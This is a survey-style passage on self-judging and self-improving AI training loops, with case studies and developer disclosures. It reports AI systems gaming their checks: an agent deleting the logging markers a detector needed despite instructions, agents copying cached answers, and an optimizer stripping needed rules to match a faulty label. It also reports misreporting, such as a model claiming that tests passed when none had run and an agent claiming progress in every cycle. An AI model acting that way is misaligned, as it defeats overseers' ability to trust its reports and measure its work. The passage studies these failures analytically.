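| After 10 rounds | 60% | 61% | 56% | 56% |
| After 50 rounds | 88% | 96% | 59% | 60% |

Accuracy stays the same in every column because the styles are equally good. Without human answers, style A eventually takes over even with the frozen judge, so most of the shift is ordinary degradation. The moving judge adds only 8 points after 50 rounds. Most published experiments run for about three rounds, when the two judges differ by less than a tenth of a point, so an experiment of that length would not detect the embedded part.

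The human answers stop the drift, but they don't return the model to an even split. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain smoothness conditions, two models that train on each other's output converge to a single stable point if every round includes enough real data. In the example, that point is about 59% with the frozen judge and 60% with the moving one.

Human labels would help much less than human answers here. If unbiased people judged 10% of the pairs instead, the average bias would fall from 2 points to 1.8, and the frozen-judge loop would still reach 86% after 50 rounds. People who choose between two of the model's answers can't restore a style the model has nearly stopped using.

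The speed could differ in practice because the example has no sampling noise and assumes the same bias on every prompt. A real DPO update could also move the model much more or much less than the labels alone would suggest.

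## Self-improving coding agents

An AI system can also improve without training, by rewriting the program around its language model. In a coding agent, this program contains the model's instructions, the tools it can call and the steps it follows. The model's weights usually stay fixed. Because the program is ordinary code, the agent can edit it, and the edited agent can make the next edit.

The judge in such a loop is usually a set of automated tests. Training cannot change them, but an agent that edits code might be able to change the tests or the records they depend on.

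### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. Real AI systems cannot produce such proofs, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with experiments. Its system changes a coding agent and counts how many programming tasks the new version solves.

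The first agent had one tool for running commands and another that could edit a file only by overwriting all of it. From there, each iteration had four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make that improvement, which produces a child.
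4. The child attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and usually attempts more tasks, up to 200 for the strongest agents.

In step 2, o1's input also includes the hidden tests for the failed task, so its proposals could leak answers into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this when they inspected the logs and edits.

The chance of picking a parent is proportional to

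$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks the agent solves and $n$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four such children gets a weight of $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.119, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. Weak agents stay in the archive because a change that lowers the score at first can lead to a better agent later. The line of descent to the best agent in one run included two such dips.

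### Gains and controls

The researchers ran 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from open-source software, and Polyglot has exercises in several programming languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the edits. It also powered the agents on SWE-bench, while OpenAI's o3-mini powered them on Polyglot. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

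| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

*Scores of the best agent on the subset of tasks used during the search.*

The best agents could view selected lines of a file and replace specific text, instead of always viewing or overwriting the whole file. They could also attempt a task several times and have a model choose between the attempts. The archive mattered most. Without it, a bad edit meant that a worse agent made the next edit, and the system made almost no progress.

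Part of the gain on Polyglot came from luck in selection. On the full benchmark, the first agent scored 14.2% and the best one 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points instead of 24. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and it counts as ordinary degradation because the tests never changed.

### Better at tasks or better at improving

A higher benchmark score shows that an agent has become better at programming tasks. Whether it has also become better at improving agents is a separate question. Let $G(m,a)$ be the average rise in score when agent $m$ edits agent $a$. A later agent $m_k$ is better at improving than the first agent $m_0$ if

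$$G(m_k, a) > G(m_0, a)$$

for the same $a$. Zhang and colleagues expect the two abilities to rise together, because editing a coding agent is itself a programming task.

The run in which the first agent makes every edit comes closest to testing whether the agents became better at making improvements. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so nearly two-thirds of the full system's gain did not require a better editor. The other 11 points are the main evidence that the agents did become better.

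In the full system, 51.3% of children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made the edits. But the share was also 32.5% in the run without an archive, where each agent edited itself, so self-modification alone cannot explain the full system's higher share. The editors in these runs also worked on different parents, while the inequality above requires them to edit the same parent. The paper reports repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

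Running the agents with other models tested how well they solved tasks, but not how well they improved themselves. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. The best Polyglot agent transferred much less well, beating the first agent by only 1.3 and 1.2 points with two Claude models, so many of its changes may have helped mainly with o3-mini.

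Two successors directly address the difference between the two abilities. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by the productivity of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 45% of tasks but its descendants average 40%, while agent B solves 35% and its descendants average 48%. A search guided by descendants' scores would favour B, even though A itself scores higher.

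Hyperagents, another successor, makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that this brought gains across several domains. The change matters most outside programming, where doing a task better doesn't necessarily make an agent better at editing code. Developers also have to protect the evaluation more carefully, since the agents can rewrite more of the system around them.

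### A perfect score from missing markers

Zhang and colleagues also used their system to reduce a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without using the tool. In one example, it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect this, the agent's code added markers to the log whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks and could score up to 2, which required real tool use throughout and no imitation.

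Over 150 iterations, one agent scored 1.67 by legitimate means, such as removing invented tool calls from the output. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. Without the markers, the detector could not find the tool calls that the model still invented.

| Part of the system | Could the agent edit it? |
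|---|---|
| Prompts, tools, workflow and logging | Yes |
| Model weights | No |
| Benchmark tests | No |
| The function that detects the markers | No, and the agent could not see it |
| The archive and the choice of parents | No |

The agent could not access the detector, but it controlled a log that the detector relied on. The researchers saw this kind of failure more often when agents could read the detector, so hiding it still helped.

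This is wireheading in the sense that the agent raised its score by controlling the measurement. It is also an embedded failure, although an edit, rather than training, changed the measurement. The edit would have been impossible if the logging code had been outside the agent. In Africa and Ting's theorem, a wireheading action is always available and always earns the maximum score, whereas this agent had to find the edit by search.

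There is little evidence that the agent meant to cheat. A comment in the edited code describes the change as a switch from text markers to a structured format, a common way to tidy a program. The edit could have been a mistake that happened to score well. Selection would favour it either way, much as the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments favoured learners that made their own targets easier.

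A well-known precedent is EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s. It invented heuristics, or rules of thumb, and valued each one by what it had helped to discover. One new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible value. Lenat found that whenever EURISKO made a valuable discovery, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because heuristics could edit any code in the program, including safeguards, he eventually put part of the code on a protected level that they could not change.

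### Hidden tests and AIDE²

AIDE², a system from the company Weco, hides its decisive test from the agent. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes the system's two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent writes and improves code for machine-learning tasks, guided by a score it can see. In the outer loop, an agent rewrites the research agent's program to make its research more efficient, and the system tests each rewrite under a fixed budget.

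In an eight-day run without human help, AIDE² found seven successive improvements. The system kept only revisions that passed hidden tests, according to the survey *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). The improvements included new ways to search for solutions and a memory that compresses earlier work, and they carried over to four benchmarks outside the run.

The research agent also cheated less, although this was not a goal of the search. On a separate family of tasks, its rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, below the 39% of a hand-engineered agent. Weco's first announcement in July 2026 had reported a fall from 63% to 34%, according to The Innermost Loop's newsletter *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026).

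The newsletter attributes the fall to selecting on the hidden score. Suppose one version of the agent raises the visible score by 5 points but the hidden score by only 1, and another raises both by 3. Selecting on the hidden score would keep the second version, even though the first gained more on the visible score. This explanation is plausible, and a matched run that selected on the visible score would test it. The final agent still cheated about a third of the time, so a hidden test in the outer loop did not stop it from gaming the visible score in the inner loop.

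*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studies the same gap on a larger scale. The agents optimize algorithms and GPU code. Across thousands of runs with three models and five types of agent, the paper compares the score an agent can see with the agent's results on held-out tasks. It treats a visible score that rises without real improvement as a central way such systems fail.

AIDE²'s seven improvements are strong evidence of progress at research tasks, but weaker evidence that it became better at improving itself. An editor whose skill never changed could also find seven improvements in a row if the first program left enough room for them. According to the survey, it is an open question whether such gains keep compounding beyond a limited set of benchmarks.

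### Optimizing towards a wrong label

A hidden or protected test is useful only if it is correct. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running loops that rewrite prompts for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. In each loop, an optimizer model proposes changes to a prompt, and the system keeps those that raise the score.

In one case, the program that imported human labels had a bug that made it mark a contract as compliant whenever a particular piece of text was missing from the record, even if the reviewer had commented that it wasn't. The program therefore labeled an agreement compliant even though it lacked legally required tax clauses.

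The agent correctly reported that the clauses were missing, but the judge compared this answer with the label and counted it as a false alarm. To fix the supposed error, the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at its job.

The faulty label did not change during the loop, so this is ordinary degradation. The case also shows how an optimizer can turn one wrong label into a lasting fault. The label would have lowered the agent's score by only one mark in a single evaluation, but in the loop it led the optimizer to remove rules that the agent needed for every other contract with the same problem.

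In another failure, the optimizer was improving a judge of code quality and replaced its entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's output no longer contained ratings, so the surrounding program silently filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system promoted the broken prompt.

A constant rating can have a lower average error than a judge's actual ratings if the judge is too generous. If the reference scores are 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives 4, 4 and 5, the judge's average error is 1.33. A constant rating of 3 has an average error of 0.67, although it doesn't distinguish better code from worse.

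Two other cases involved agents and prompts that gamed a fixed score:

- **Cached answers:** Agents with access to files found the results of earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers. They scored 100% on a set of 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% when they had no access to files. One case had a faulty reference answer that no honest analysis would produce, so the perfect score exposed the cheating.
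- **Preferred phrases:** The optimizer filled an agent's explanations with terms that the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects.

Wahi now plants impossible cases in test sets. Fixed mechanical rules also check every proposed change, and no model can overrule a rejection. In about 50 iterations, these checks and the later re-evaluations blocked or reversed 13 changes, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

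However, mechanical rules cannot correct a bad label. One of Wahi's rules keeps a change only if the measured pass rate does not fall, and deleting the tax rules made the agent agree with the faulty label. A held-out set would not reveal the problem either if the same program had imported that set's labels.

Wahi also tried to improve the code-quality judge by rewriting its instructions. Four rounds of rewriting lowered exact agreement with the reference scores from 46.3% to 42.6%. Requiring the judge to write an explanation before its score then raised agreement to 51.9%. The benchmark had only 54 items, so this last gain amounts to about five of them. A model had supplied 39 of the reference scores.

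### Agent loops that mistake stagnation for progress

A judge can also fail because it has no access to the result that matters. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent repeatedly edit a website to get more visitors to sign up. A simulation supplied the visitors, whose chance of signing up depended on features of the finished site, such as text length, page size and the number of steps in the form. The agent had no access to the simulation.

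The researchers kept the agent the same and varied how the loop decided whether to accept each change:

- The agent judged its own work.
- A stronger model read the whole site, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts, but could not see the number of sign-ups.
- A program accepted a change only if sign-ups rose.

The agent reported that it had improved the site in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them. When the agent judged its own work, the loop accepted every change. The site eventually had 19% fewer sign-ups than its best version, because nothing stopped later changes from undoing earlier gains.

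The stronger judge did not solve the problem. Of the changes it accepted, 44% reduced sign-ups, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. It made these errors despite instructions to reject changes without good evidence and a warning that decorative additions could put visitors off.

On a second task, where the judge could verify success by reading the finished work, it accepted no false progress. Its errors on the first task therefore came largely from missing information. Park and Choi also tested whether the agent benefited from seeing the sign-up figures. Average sign-ups were 113.0 when the agent saw them and 110.0 when it learned only whether the loop had accepted its change, so most of the benefit seems to come from accepting the right changes.

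The judge's weights stayed fixed, and even a judge that never changed at all would have had no access to the sign-ups, so the failure is better explained as ordinary degradation than as embedded failure. The pilot was small and its simulated visitors followed a simple formula, so the error rates may be quite different with real people.

Park and Choi based the experiment on a real deployment that they observed for six weeks. Its agent received credit for producing new analysis, and the loop accepted every cycle it evaluated while real outcomes stagnated. The behaviour changed once a separate program began checking outcomes instead. A single deployment cannot establish the cause, so they built the controlled version.

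### Code models trained on code they reviewed

A model can also review its own code to choose what enters its training data. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, tested this with four small code models over five rounds. In each round, the current model wrote programs, a review stage selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those for 3,000 steps.

They compared five kinds of review:

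- **No review:** The model trained on whatever it wrote.
- **Compilation:** A program passed if Python could compile it, which shows that its syntax is valid but not that it works.
- **Simple quality rules:** A program passed if it was long enough and not too repetitive.
- **Self-review by verdict:** The model scored each of 20,000 programs by $\log P(\text{good}) - \log P(\text{bad})$, using the probabilities it gave to those two words as its verdict. The top quarter passed.
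- **Self-review by perplexity:** The quarter of the programs that the model found least surprising passed.

The table shows the share of problems solved in a single attempt on HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems with tests.

| Model | Before the loop | No review | Best outside check | Best self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1B | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2, 3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
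| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama, 7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model got much worse under every kind of review. Much of the damage is ordinary model collapse, since the models also declined without a judge.

Song, Cai and Zhao conclude that stable training needs external verification, but these results only weakly support that. Self-review did better than the external checks for three of the four models. On MBPP+, another set of Python problems, StarCoder2 and Code Llama did best with no review. The comparisons appear to rest on single runs, so small differences mean little.

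The outside checks were also very weak. In a sample of 500 programs from the first round with the compilation check, 88% counted as valid, but most of those had stopped because a software library was missing. Only 12% of the sample ran without an error. None of the checks tested whether a program solved its problem, so the experiment provides little evidence about outside checks that do.

A small amount of verified outside data did not help either. With a filter that kept only programs that ran, the model retained about 25% of its original score after five rounds. When fresh, verified code made up 5% of the training data, the model retained 18%. In the language-model experiment of Shumailov and colleagues, by contrast, keeping 10% of the original text prevented most of the damage.

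The paper also proves when self-review becomes useless. Let $p(c)$ be the probability that the model writes program $c$, and $r(c)$ the probability that the reviewer accepts it. The accepted programs then follow the distribution

$$q(c) = \frac{p(c)\,r(c)}{\sum_{c'} p(c')\,r(c')}.$$

If $r$ is the same for every program the model writes, it cancels and $q = p$, so training continues as if there were no review.

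Song, Cai and Zhao argue that when a model reviews its own programs, the scores it gives gradually rise while the programs get worse. But a general rise in scores would not weaken the verdict-based review they used, because it always kept the top quarter. That review would fail only if the ranking stopped separating good programs from bad ones.

There is some evidence that Qwen2.5-Coder got worse at reviewing its own programs over successive rounds. In the fifth round, 32.0% of the programs it selected by self-review counted as valid, compared with 33.4% in the loop without review. But its ranking may have been equally poor at finding valid programs in the first round. Ranking a fixed set of programs in every round would show whether the reviewer deteriorated, and a run with a frozen reviewer would show how much harm the deterioration did.

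## Self-judging in the training of released models

Meta built its self-rewarding models as research prototypes in which one model did nearly all the judging. Developers of released models usually combine model judgments with known answers, executed tests and human labels. Documents from Anthropic, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek show that their models grade training data for themselves or their successors, but they don't show how much of the training depends on those grades.

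### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at Anthropic to avoid harm without asking people which answers were harmful. They wrote 16 short principles, and a model applied them.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, four times per prompt. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the first answer recommended an app, and the revision refused and explained why. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful. This stage had no judge in the usual sense, because nothing compared a revision with the original and rejected the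 worse one.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a separate feedback model chose the less harmful one according to a randomly chosen principle. This produced 182,831 labels, which the researchers combined with 135,296 human labels for helpfulness to train a reward model. Reinforcement learning then proceeded as it had for InstructGPT, with the frozen reward model as the judge.

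In one variant, the feedback model reasoned before choosing. Its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and the assistant trained on them gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% helped. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 99% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 4.6 points and a 60% preference to 0.4, so the limit stopped the reward model from learning very large differences from uncertain judgments.

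Too much training still caused reward hacking. The assistant became overly harsh or added stock reassurance to most of its answers to provocative prompts. The reward model stayed fixed during reinforcement learning, so this was ordinary reward hacking.

Crowdworkers, who provided the external check, found the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. However, the researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained their objections over evasive ones. The people who labelled the older training data had no such instruction and probably rewarded evasion. Part of the new assistant's advantage may therefore come from the change in instructions.

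### Claude's constitution as a source of training data

Anthropic has used methods based on Constitutional AI to train its Claude models since 2023. In January 2026, it replaced its list of principles with a long document that also explains the reasons behind them. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, Claude uses this document to create training data, including conversations, answers that fit the document's values, and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic can use all of these to train future versions.

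One version of Claude can therefore judge data for a later one. The announcement does not state which version makes the rankings, so it is unclear whether the judge stays fixed or changes. It also does not state how much the rankings count compared with other signals, or whether people check them.

The written criteria provide some stability because every version reads the same text, though a later version could interpret it differently. The criteria are not entirely independent of the model, since Anthropic asked earlier versions of Claude, as well as outside experts, for feedback while writing them. Anyone can reuse the full text of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) to test how other models apply it, but outsiders cannot inspect the rankings used to train Claude.

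### Kimi K2's critic

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2 in July 2025. According to Kimi's release page, the model acts as its own critic on tasks without a checkable answer, such as writing a research report.

Moonshot first taught the model to judge by fine-tuning it on public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, K2 then wrote several answers to each open-ended prompt and ranked them by comparing them in pairs. It used three kinds of written criteria:

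- **Core rubrics** covered clarity, conversational fluency and an objective tone.
- **Prescriptive rubrics** were meant to prevent reward hacking. They prohibited opening with a compliment to the user and explaining why the answer was good.
- **Task-specific rubrics** came from Moonshot's own data team.

K2 could weigh most of these criteria against its own preferences. The ban on self-justification targets the kind of self-praise that fooled the judge in *OPD Before RL*.

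Moonshot also kept updating the critic with results from checkable tasks. If the critic ranks a program that fails its tests above one that passes, the test results expose the mistake and training can correct it. The critic therefore changes throughout training, partly in response to information from outside the model.

K2's critic resembles the discriminator that Ye and colleagues kept correcting with GPT-5-Chat's answers. But those corrections covered the same kind of answers the discriminator had to score, whereas K2's critic has to apply what it learns from mathematics and code to advice or fiction. If it prefers overconfident advice, there are no test results to correct it.

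Moonshot warns of a similar problem with its rubrics, which may favour confident answers even to ambiguous questions because they discourage disclaimers and reward a single clear recommendation. This would be ordinary degradation, since the fault is in the written criteria and a frozen critic would apply them too.

In July 2025, K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall in a public comparison based on more than 3,000 blind votes. The ranking is an external check on the finished model, but it does not show how much the critic contributed, and voters may also like confident answers.

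Moonshot extended the approach in its next model. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes using generative reward models (language models that write evaluations) to judge coding and search agents as well as chat. These reward models add finer distinctions to rewards from verified results, and Moonshot varied their rubrics to reduce reward hacking. The older K2 also checked answers to synthetic visual puzzles, so it graded some of its successor's training attempts. The paper does not specify whether the other judges changed during training.

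### DeepSeek-V3's votes

The Chinese company DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3's own judgments in training the model. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek scored answers with rules and tests wherever possible. For other questions, it used a reward model trained from V3's fine-tuned weights. Following the Constitutional AI approach, it also had V3 vote on answers to open-ended questions and used the results as feedback.

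On RewardBench, a test of how well models pick the better of two answers, V3 scored 87.0% with a single vote and 89.6% with a majority vote of six. Its reasoning score rose from 84.3% to 89.2%, but its score for ordinary chat stayed at 96.9%. DeepSeek says the self-feedback notably improved V3's performance in subjective evaluations, but gives no figure for its contribution.

For another part of the data, the older DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote responses for creative writing, role-play and simple questions, and human annotators checked them before DeepSeek-V3 trained on them.

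### A proof writer and its verifier

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate system for mathematical proofs. A proof often has no final answer to compare with a known one, so mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers trained a verifier to find faults and predict these scores.

In the first version, the verifier could earn full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the fault it described did not exist. The researchers therefore trained a meta-verifier on experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses and included its score in the verifier's reward. The average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but this is weak evidence of improvement because the meta-verifier both produced these scores and contributed to the reward.

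The model that wrote the proofs had a different fault. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one response, it often claimed that the proof was correct even though the verifier could easily find errors. The researchers changed its reward to

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m,$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the model gives itself, and $m$ is the quality of its self-assessment. The reward also requires the correct format.

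Suppose the verifier scores a proof 0. If the model gives its own proof a perfect score, its reward is 0. If it identifies the flaw and explains it well, its reward is 0.24. A proof that the verifier scores 1, with an accurate self-assessment, gets the full reward of 1. Unlike in Africa and Ting's experiment, a top self-grade helps only if it matches the verifier's score.

The verifier was not fully independent of the proof writer, because both came from the same line of models. In each round, the researchers trained the verifier first and then used its weights as the starting point for the proof writer. The verifier also changed between rounds, and from the second round on it started from weights that combined proof writing and verification.

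Labelling also became automatic. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the system used meta-verification to check any faults it reported. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine fault, it received a 1. The system discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

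Repeated checking works well against flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If each analysis has an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw, eight analyses find it at least once 57% of the time, and 64 analyses find it 99.9% of the time. But if the verifier cannot recognise the flaw, more analyses do not help. The flawed proof still gets a 1, and the next verifier trains on that label, which could embed the failure.

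Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, but give no rate of agreement. The results on competition problems are stronger evidence, because experts graded the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The proofs that fully solved their problems had passed all 64 of the model's own checks. When the model failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proof. The judge therefore remained useful as it was updated, but without a frozen-judge control we cannot tell whether updating it helped.

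### The model as its own reward model

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek stopped using reward models that output only a number. On tasks that are hard to verify, the model in training now judges the answers itself according to rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and answering together. DeepSeek needed only a small set of human annotations for this. It calls the resulting scores highly robust but presents no measurements alongside that claim.

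The description also leaves out what determines the reward for a good judgment. Rewarding agreement with human annotations allows outside information to correct the judge, but if the reward comes from the model's own verdicts about its judgments, the judge could drift as it did in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*.

DeepSeek used this training to produce more than ten specialist models, then combined their abilities in one final model. The final model generated its own answers, and training moved its token probabilities towards the specialists'. No judge scored the answers at this stage, but the final model could still learn behaviours that a specialist had learned from a faulty judge.

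In one evaluation, DeepSeek combined self-judging with an external check. The model filtered its own informal solutions to mathematics problems, and an agent used the remaining ones to guide its formal proofs. A proof counted only if a proof checker accepted it. A mistake in the model's judging could waste effort or discard a useful idea, but it could not make an invalid proof count as correct.

### What developers disclose

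| System | Judge for open-ended tasks or proofs | Does training change the judge? | External check | Failure or risk described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI, 2022 | A feedback model, then a reward model | No | Human helpfulness labels and crowdworkers' comparisons | Harsh or formulaic answers |
| Claude, 2026 | Claude, for at least some rankings | Not disclosed | Not disclosed for the rankings | None specific to the rankings |
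| Kimi K2 | The model itself | Yes, continually | Known answers and tests | Possible bias towards confident answers |
| Kimi K2.5 | Generative reward models | Not disclosed | Verified results on checkable tasks | Reward hacking, as a risk |
| DeepSeek-V3 | A reward model and V3's own votes | Not disclosed for the votes | Rules, tests and reference answers on other tasks | Reward hacking, as a risk |
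| DeepSeekMath-V2 | A verifier from the same line of models | Yes, between rounds | Expert scores, then expert spot checks | Invented faults and approval of flawed proofs |
| DeepSeek-V4 | The model itself | Yes, along with its answers | A small set of human annotations | None given with the method |

None of these descriptions says how much of the total training signal came from the model's own judgments, and none compares a moving judge with a frozen copy. Anthropic publishes the share of its code that Claude writes, but that figure can't be used to estimate the share of training data that Claude grades, because Claude could write most of the code and still grade little of the data.

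Outsiders could carry out part of the third test on models with public weights by having successive releases judge the same set of answers of known quality. This would reveal any drift between releases but not its cause, because the releases also differ in their original training data and design. Testing the intermediate versions that labelled the data would be more informative.

### Who sets the goals and the tests

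Sceptics argue that a model trained this way is not really improving itself. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) attributes many recent gains to tasks that a program can check automatically. Something still has to supply the training signal and change it when necessary. Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, and cites an experiment in which agents did the engineering for research projects but failed to recognise when an approach had stopped working.

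The developers' documents support much of this. People wrote the principles and many of the rubrics, and mathematicians scored the first proofs. DeepSeek used rules wherever it could in training V3, and Moonshot updated K2's critic with results from checkable tasks. Wen and co-authors also conclude in their survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, that existing studies do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement, although some systems have improved how they produce later updates.

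People can set the goals without controlling how a model applies them. In Constitutional AI, people wrote 16 principles, and a model used them to make 182,831 judgments.

A loop can also use less human judgment as it continues, as happened in the last two rounds of DeepSeekMath-V2. The finished model still wrote proofs that experts accepted, which suggests that a loop need not break down as soon as people stop labelling. Two rounds are too few to show how long a loop could continue without new human scores.
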